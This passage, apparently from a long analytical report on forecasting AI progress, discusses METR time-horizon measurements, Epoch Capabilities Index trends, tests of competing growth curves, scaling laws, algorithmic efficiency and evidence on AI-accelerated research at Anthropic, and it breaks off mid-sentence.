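For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The formula then gives a 95% horizon of five minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the headline figure doesn't measure reliable performance. METR publishes 80% horizons but considers much higher rates impractical to measure, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

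A model's chances of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's earlier estimate of that horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

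### How much the horizon depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its test, with 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of those 31.

The table shows how the new tasks changed the time horizons of five models, and includes a prediction from benchmark scores alone. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with capability, C. Their formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58).

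| Model | Capability (C) | Predicted horizon | METR, version 1.0 | METR, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The predictions are within a factor of about 2.4 of METR's results, while the horizons span a factor of 60. Both Claude models beat their predictions, which would make sense if Anthropic concentrates on programming, since programming makes up much of METR's test. In the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or 4.5 index points. At 14 points a year, it doubles about every four months.

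In version 1.1, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. METR thinks the added tasks follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. Extending both post-2023 trends for two years gives horizons about 2.2 times longer with the new version.

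In March 2026, METR tested how much its other choices mattered. It had just corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat and inflated recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter. The tests focused on Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the limit of the task set.

| Change to the analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | falls from 12 to 9 hours | almost doubles, to over 2 hours |
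| Use only private tasks | 40% lower | about 25% lower |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 36% lower | 9% higher |

The result in the first row looks odd, since better performance shortens the 50% horizon. This happens because the formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Across recent models, other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

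The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a public set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one problem that its predecessor had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Task lengths are uncertain because people work at different speeds. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. It was very unsure how much correcting for this would lower those horizons, and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

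Errors in the human task times affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would change too.

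The scale also depends on which people it uses for comparison and whether they have AI help. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different benchmark, uses language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI assistance. METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. People with this help finish sooner, which makes the same AI model's horizon look shorter.

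### Where the measurement stops working

METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's 50% point to locate it, and no task in version 1.1 takes people much more than 30 hours. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 solved at least sometimes. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's estimate, then about 14 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

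Claude Mythos Preview went past the usable range of METR's tasks in May 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus correctly points out that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure the 80% horizon, but that horizon changes most with the choice of curve.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work lasting weeks. Forecasters have instead used capability scores to estimate horizons that METR couldn't measure. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Ho and colleagues' formula comes from models with horizons of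 at most a few hours, so using it this way assumes the same relationship holds for tasks more than ten times longer.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is close to the four-month doubling time implied by the capability index.

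### Do the scales overstate practical ability?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its sample of human workers too small and biased, to reveal much about real work. METR's original paper had already listed many of the differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can mark every answer, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few tasks require sparing use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

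Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct check. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the reported figures. Both predictions exceed the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart Naam uses, which is 4 hours for Mythos Preview. That horizon is still 27 times Google's reported figure and 15 times OpenAI's.

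Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two ranges of length, and METR's formula can convert these rates into approximate horizons. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

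| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The 80% values are weaker evidence because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. They are also the most sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfill. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that does everything else perfectly still succeeds only 90% of the time. Naam's adjustment accounts for such requests in October, and he says the uncertainty in that adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

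At 50% success, OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about 18 times shorter than the working week that METR reports for Astra. Part of this gap exists because the two scales count different people's time. METR times workers who are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a tenfold adjustment would reduce the gap to a factor of about 2 at 50% success, and the gaps at 80% from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Ten is the high end of Naam's range, so the real gaps are probably larger than these.

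Success rates also vary by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average across these jobs depends heavily on what employees delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed as the models improved. If employees now delegate harder work, the growth in success rates understates the models' progress.

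Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to a model. It is a much weaker reason not to use these scales to compare models, because even a large gap between test tasks and office work, if constant, would not change the models' order or growth rate. A horizon can also understate what models can do on some clearly specified work. The METR researcher who counted the long tasks notes that agents had already built an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

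METR's November tests address part of the objection by including work that depends on judgment. When models designed new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grades on the design task rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. These grades have no unit comparable to hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

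## Which curve fits: tests on data the curve has not seen

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon give forecasters several years of comparable scores to extrapolate. Many curves fit those scores closely but give very different forecasts. Forecasters can compare the curves by fitting each one to the earlier scores and checking how well it predicts the later ones.

### Why very different curves fit the same past

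A straight line adds the same amount every year. A line with one break adds one fixed amount each year until some date and a different fixed amount after it. An exponential adds more each year, in proportion to the level it has reached. An S-curve starts like an exponential and then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

Whether a trend is linear or exponential depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially in hours, but its logarithm grows linearly. Index points behave like that logarithm, so if the index itself rose exponentially, each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last.

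An exponential and an S-curve are especially hard to tell apart. Suppose they start with the same doubling time, and let n be the number of doubling times since the S-curve's midpoint, where it reaches half its ceiling. Before the midpoint, n is negative. Then

exponential ÷ S-curve = 1 + 2ⁿ

| Time | S-curve, as share of its ceiling | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings before the midpoint | 11% | 1.1 |
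| 1 doubling before | 33% | 1.5 |
| Midpoint | 50% | 2 |
| 1 doubling after | 67% | 3 |
| 3 doublings after | 89% | 9 |

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that its time horizons could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. A single measurement therefore could not show which of the two curves fits until the S-curve had reached its midpoint, when its growth rate would already have halved.

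Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's task results, including one that levels off, and found that all four fit equally well but give forecasts that differ by years. The straight line gives a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the horizon passes 125 years of human work, and a quadratic, which accelerates, gives July 2028 to March 2032.

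Judging curves by how closely they fit past data also unfairly favors flexible ones. A line with a break can always fit old scores at least as well as a line without one, because its two slopes can be equal.

### Testing a curve on later scores

In an expanding-window test, a forecaster fits a curve to only the earliest scores, predicts the next few months and records the error. The forecaster then adds the next score to the fitting data and repeats this until no scores are left. A more flexible curve does not automatically do better on this test, because a curve that bends to match chance variation in the early scores will tend to miss the later ones.

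The table shows four steps of such a test, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 index scores for models that set a new record. One line is fitted to every record since GPT-4, and the other only to reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The error is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Last score used | New records in the next six months | Error of line through all records | Error of line through reasoning models |
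|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2 | 10.5 points | no reasoning models yet |
| December 2024 | 3 | 6.7 points | only two models to fit |
| June 2025 | 3 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| December 2025 | 4 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |

In June 2024 the line through all records was rising 2.3 points a year. Six months later, o1 scored almost 13 points above that line's prediction. Nothing in the earlier scores suggested a jump that large. By mid-2025 the two lines predicted about equally well, and the separate line became more accurate only in the last step. A forecaster at the time would have had older versions of these scores, so their errors would have been somewhat different.

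### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a full version of this test in April. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

| Curve | How the score rises |
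|---|---|
| One straight line | by the same amount every year |
| Two separate lines | steadily within reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | steadily before and after a date chosen to fit the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | with very slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | by a yearly gain that itself grows by a fixed amount |
| Power law | by a yearly gain that grows as a power of time |
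| Exponential | by a yearly gain that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | ever faster, reaching infinity at a finite date |

The first fitting windows ended between January 2024, for METR's time horizon, and January 2025, for WeirdML, so that every curve had at least four or five points. Epoch AI then measured each curve's error in predicting the next score and all scores within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before seeing the results, it chose the six-month error as the main criterion, because longer forecasts would have left too little data to check them.

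Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This is unsurprising over six months, because lines rising 14 and 16 points a year end up only one point apart.

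WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up focus on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. They also cover many of the same models, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. Epoch AI warns that skills whose results are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

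The study is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but it could not have shown that an S-curve fits better, because none of its eight curves levels off.

### How firm is the 2024 break?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date when growth changed instead of sorting models by type. It tried 5,000 possible break dates on the 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the break at April 8, 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. On two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, the odds favored the broken line over a single straight one by roughly 13 to 1 and 6 to 1.

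Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times. The 90% range runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, so the April date is only a rough estimate. That date is five months before the first reasoning models, while a similar analysis of METR's horizons put their break in October 2024, with a speedup of 40%. Epoch AI's analysis also left out smooth acceleration, which might fit the same 17 points without any break.

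METR's doubling times also depend on the starting date. The table uses figures METR published in January 2026. It extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Models used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 24 hours |
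| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 49 hours |

METR's November tests put Astra's time horizon at about a working week, or some 40 hours, which is closest to the fastest rate's forecast. But the starting horizon is uncertain, with a range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Doubling every 130.8 days would also reach 40 hours from a start of about 9, while doubling every 196.5 days would fall short even from 12.2. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks, but those tasks would have to overstate Astra's horizon considerably for the slowest rate to fit.

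Each of these rates is based on only a few models. For the January version, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, 11 of which had set records. Its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR calculated the rates before correcting the error that had inflated recent models' horizons, so the faster two are probably a few percent too fast.

A single release can change a slope even more. In its September data, Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models improved 6 points a year and reasoning models 14. The first figure is low largely because GPT-4 scored 126.2 as early as March 2023. Nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it, by 0.3 points. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points. A line fitted without GPT-4 rises 10.8 points a year, which would mean reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast. GPT-4 belongs in the record, but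 the estimate of a twofold speedup is not firm because it depends so heavily on that one early model.

Counting only record-setting models adds a bias. A score that is too high by chance is more likely to set a record, and more competitors mean more chances for such errors. The effect is probably small over several years, because leading models' scores have 90% ranges of about 3 points either way, while the record rose 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The bias matters more for slopes measured over a few months.

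Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because each small gain appears right away instead of with the next big model. Epoch AI's April study therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases of three companies whether or not they set records, and the other two turned the records into daily values, one filling in the gaps between releases and the other leaving them. The broad conclusions held in all four.

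METR's scale is also uneven in the range that models crossed around 2024. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

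This does not explain away the break on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, because METR's straight-line assumption had smoothed over the flat stretch. The chart tracks ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Together, the tests make it likely that measured progress in programming and mathematics has been faster since 2024 than before. They give much weaker evidence of how much faster it has been, and they can't distinguish a sudden break from a gradual speedup over a year or so.

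### A forecast checked against GPT-6 Astra

The ECI break also allows a test on a model that did not exist when Epoch AI fitted the line. The best model in the December 2025 data was Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, released on November 18. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which is 289 days or 0.79 years later. At the faster rate,

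154.0 + 15.5 × 0.79 = 166.2

Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 166. The table compares this forecast with others for the same day.

| Method | Latest data used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro plus 8.3 points a year (rate before the break) | December 2025 | 160.6 |
| Straight line through all records since GPT-4 | December 2025 | 162.6 |
| Line through reasoning models | December 2025 | 163.8 |
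| Epoch AI's line through reasoning models | June 2026 | 165.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro plus 15.5 points a year | December 2025 | 166.2 |

The old rate clearly fails. The near-perfect result in the last row is partly luck, because the line through reasoning models used almost the same evidence and came out more than two points lower. The two rates differ partly because Epoch AI made its broken line continuous, which turned the jump to reasoning models into a steeper slope. Epoch AI's June line had a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which includes the forecast from the single straight line.

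Refitting the index adds further uncertainty to the comparison because it changes models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 153.99 to 153.06 between the December and September versions, and starting from the lower score would have given a forecast of 165.3. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161.06 in the September 1 data to a rounded 162 when Epoch AI announced Astra's score. Shifts of up to a point are too small to make the old rate's forecast accurate, but they are as large as the differences between the better forecasts.

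The combined score also hides uneven progress. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Later results can also test claims of a second acceleration in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Claude Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index, but was roughly on trend when others converted its score to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He thought one model was too little evidence and named results to watch, including whether Mythos would reach an 80% time horizon of 6 hours and whether the next big releases would beat the ECI trend. METR later measured Mythos's 80% time horizon at about 4 hours. Claude Fable 5 and Astra both came within a point of the ECI trend, so the index shows no clear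 second acceleration.

### Has the S-curve started to bend?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-developed case for a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and got a midpoint of June 6, 2025. On that curve, the fastest growth was already over. METR had dismissed S-curves because it saw no slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

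The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Under Ge and colleagues' method, a 50% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about 900 times as much as a 50% error for GPT-4, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

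Later models provide the missing test of the S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. The longest horizon in June 2025 was about an hour and a half, so a curve with its midpoint then has a ceiling of roughly three hours. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and even the low end of the estimate's range, 5 hours, is above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. The base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning ability was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's original exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives a horizon of nearly 7 hours by then. Because the reasoning ability would already be halfway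 to its limit, the horizon could only roughly double after that, to around 13 hours.

That bend has not appeared either. Astra's working week is about three times as long, and METR's November update found that growth on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than those in METR's older test could be unusually easy or hard for AI relative to their length, which would bend the curve upward or downward with no change in the models.

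Ge and colleagues described their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and part of their argument still holds even though the curve failed. They proved that when the contributions of several technologies multiply and each follows an S-curve, the product can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint. Growth that has long been exponential could therefore slow suddenly if no new method arrives in time, and curve fitting cannot predict whether one will.

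The clearest sign of slowing so far is the weak growth Naam reports in the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI, though the 50% horizon there kept rising steadily.

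## What moves the scores: compute, better methods and AI's help with research

Forecasting benchmark scores from training compute takes several steps. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, which tends to raise its benchmark scores. Better methods can also lower the error and raise scores without extra compute. In 2026 there were signs that AI systems were helping developers find better methods faster.

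### From compute to prediction error

If a developer divides a compute budget C between parameters and training tokens in the best way, the Chinchilla scaling law reduces to

L = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

L and E are again the loss and the part of it that no model can remove, α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens, and k is a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.3, which makes γ about 0.15. A hundredfold increase in compute then halves the removable part of the loss, because 100^−0.15 is 0.5. With compute growing 5x a year, that increase takes just under three years.

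Researchers usually test scaling laws on finished runs. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) tested one on a run still in progress, the Marin Hero Run. Marin is an open project that publishes its training logs. The model has about 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Marin had already trained four smaller models and extrapolated a scaling law from them. Li and Liu made a rival forecast with TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts missing values in tables of numbers. They gave it data from the same four runs plus five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run, then froze the forecast on August 25, 2026.

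By September 24, Marin had logged 14 more measurements. The table gives the average error of each forecast in nats, the usual unit of loss, and as a percentage of perplexity, which equals e^L.

| Forecast | Data used | Average error (nats) | Error in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN with early results | four smaller runs and the start of the large run | 0.0216 | about 2% |
| Marin's scaling law | four smaller runs | 0.0576 | about 6% |
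| TabPFN without early results | four smaller runs | 0.0788 | about 8% |

TabPFN's forecast won because it used the early results, and without them it did worse than Marin's simple formula. The formula's 6% error is therefore the better guide for predicting a run before it begins, and it is small enough to be useful. But the test covered only the first 14.6% of training, so it doesn't show how well either method predicted the finished model. Li and Liu also settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived.

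They ran a similar test on seven completed runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. Adding data from the first 20% of each run cut the average error on the rest from 0.058 to 0.025 nats, but it helped on only four of the seven. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, did slightly better with the same data. The largest of these runs used thousands of times less compute than GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used.

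Loss depends on the training text as well as on compute. The DataDecide project trained models of 14 sizes on 25 mixtures of text, with 100 tokens per parameter, so a model's size fixed its compute. Size explained 97.6% of the variation in loss across all the models. Among models of the same size, the choice of text explained 99.2% of the variation. When Li and Liu hid which mixture each model had used, their error in predicting the final loss of larger models rose about sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.112 nats. A forecast based on compute can therefore predict the average model's loss well and still miss the difference between models from two developers who used equal compute.

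### From prediction error to a test score

Loss averages a model's errors over a huge amount of text, most of it unrelated to any particular test. A benchmark score depends on a few answers. For a 20-token answer that earns credit only if every token is right,

chance = e^(−20 × average loss on the answer)

For a 20-token answer, cutting the average loss per token from 0.10 to 0.05 nats raises a model's chance of success from 14% to 37%. A drop of 0.05 nats in the model's overall loss could produce that improvement if the loss on the answer fell equally, or no improvement if the model got better only at other kinds of text. Likewise, if the 0.0576-nat error of Marin's law applied in full to such an answer, the predicted chance of success would be wrong by a factor of about three.

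Li and Liu describe several ways researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a few underlying abilities to describe existing models' results on many benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues trained small models of different sizes and used intermediate losses to predict scores. Lourie and colleagues titled their 2025 study of the problem *Scaling laws are unreliable for downstream tasks*, and Li and Liu agree that predictability depends on the setting.

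Their own results show how quickly errors can grow as the predicted models get larger. They used DataDecide models of up to 530 million parameters to predict larger models' average accuracy on ten tests. The average error was 0.8 percentage points for models with 750 million parameters and 2.5 points for models with a billion. The forecasts for the billion-parameter models were 2.4 points too low on average, so nearly all the error was underestimation. The average error was 5.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 0.5 points on MMLU. MMLU may have been easy to predict because models this small score little better than chance on it.

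A billion-parameter model is only about twice the size of the largest models in the examples. Forecasters of frontier models must extrapolate much further and also allow for post-training, which can change scores without a matching change in loss.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

This uncertain link became a policy question on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on evolving limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity to measure ability, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

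A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is useful to forecasters mainly because it falls smoothly as compute rises and, unlike a test score, does not hit a ceiling once models solve every problem. But perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text and the figures are adjusted for any difference in how the models divide it into tokens.

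Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who co-wrote a 2020 paper that helped establish scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

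The objection is stronger for current models than it would have been for GPT-3. When developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining, perplexity reflected most of the improvement that compute produced. It reflects less of it as post-training grows, so even a good forecast of perplexity is becoming less useful for predicting benchmark scores.

### How fast methods improve

Analysts measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate holds, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today has an effective compute of about 6×10²⁷ FLOP, the amount needed to match it with last year's methods.

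A sixfold rate is twice the threefold rate that Epoch AI used to calculate the best length for a training run. Such estimates depend on how performance is measured, because capability scores reflect improvements in both pretraining and post-training, while prediction error mostly reflects improvements in pretraining.

Compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 6x a year, so effective compute grows 30x a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 53% of that growth and compute for 47%. Scores on Ho and colleagues' scale rose by the equivalent of about 13 index points a year. If index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds about 9 points. The table uses this rough conversion to show how a change in either input would affect scores.

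| Growth in compute | Growth in methods | Effective compute | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 13 |
| 3.6× (run length stops growing) | 6× | 22× | 12 |
| 1.49× (cheaper chips only) | 6× | 9× | 8 |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 10 |
| 5× | none | 5× | 6 |

On these figures, slower growth in the length of training runs would barely affect the scores. Even a developer that stopped increasing its spending would still get almost two-thirds of the yearly gain. The calculation is also consistent with GPT-5's gains from a smaller training run.

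The second and third rows assume, perhaps wrongly, that methods keep improving sixfold when compute slows. One objection is that many gains depend on scale. A new method can lower the loss by the same proportion at every size, or make the loss fall faster as compute grows. In the second case, no single number describes how much compute the method saves.

For example, suppose the removable error falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one, and that the two perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To match the new method, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

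(C / 10¹⁸)^0.2

The new method saves no compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²³ FLOP and by a factor of 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grow 5x a year, this measured saving grows 1.38x a year (5^0.2), even though nobody has invented anything new. An analyst would record the growth as algorithmic progress, but it would stop when compute stopped growing.

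Methods also depend on compute if researchers need chips to test their ideas, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. If either dependence is strong, compute accounts for more than the 47% in the simple split, and the third row of the table is too optimistic.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Some forecasters expected the speedup that came with reasoning models and reinforcement learning to fade. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. In one of its scenarios, the time horizon returns to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

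The argument depends on the fact that one part of a compute budget cannot keep growing faster than the whole. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, or three orders of magnitude a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of a run's compute, it can grow little faster than the run's total, which grows 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase yields roughly the same improvement, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning falls by more than three-quarters.

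By early December 2026, that slowdown had not appeared in either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the estimated pace, reinforcement learning should have caught up with pretraining within months, but the faster growth has lasted about two years. Either developers increased reinforcement learning more slowly than the estimate implied, or something else has made up for the lost growth.

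Public data isn't enough to separate these explanations, because developers rarely disclose how they divide training compute. The prediction also had a deadline of 2027. Its logic still holds for any input that starts small, including the use of AI agents in research.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most direct evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The data covered unreleased models, training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

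METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about two years of earlier progress in one. The estimate changes considerably with the method, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report:

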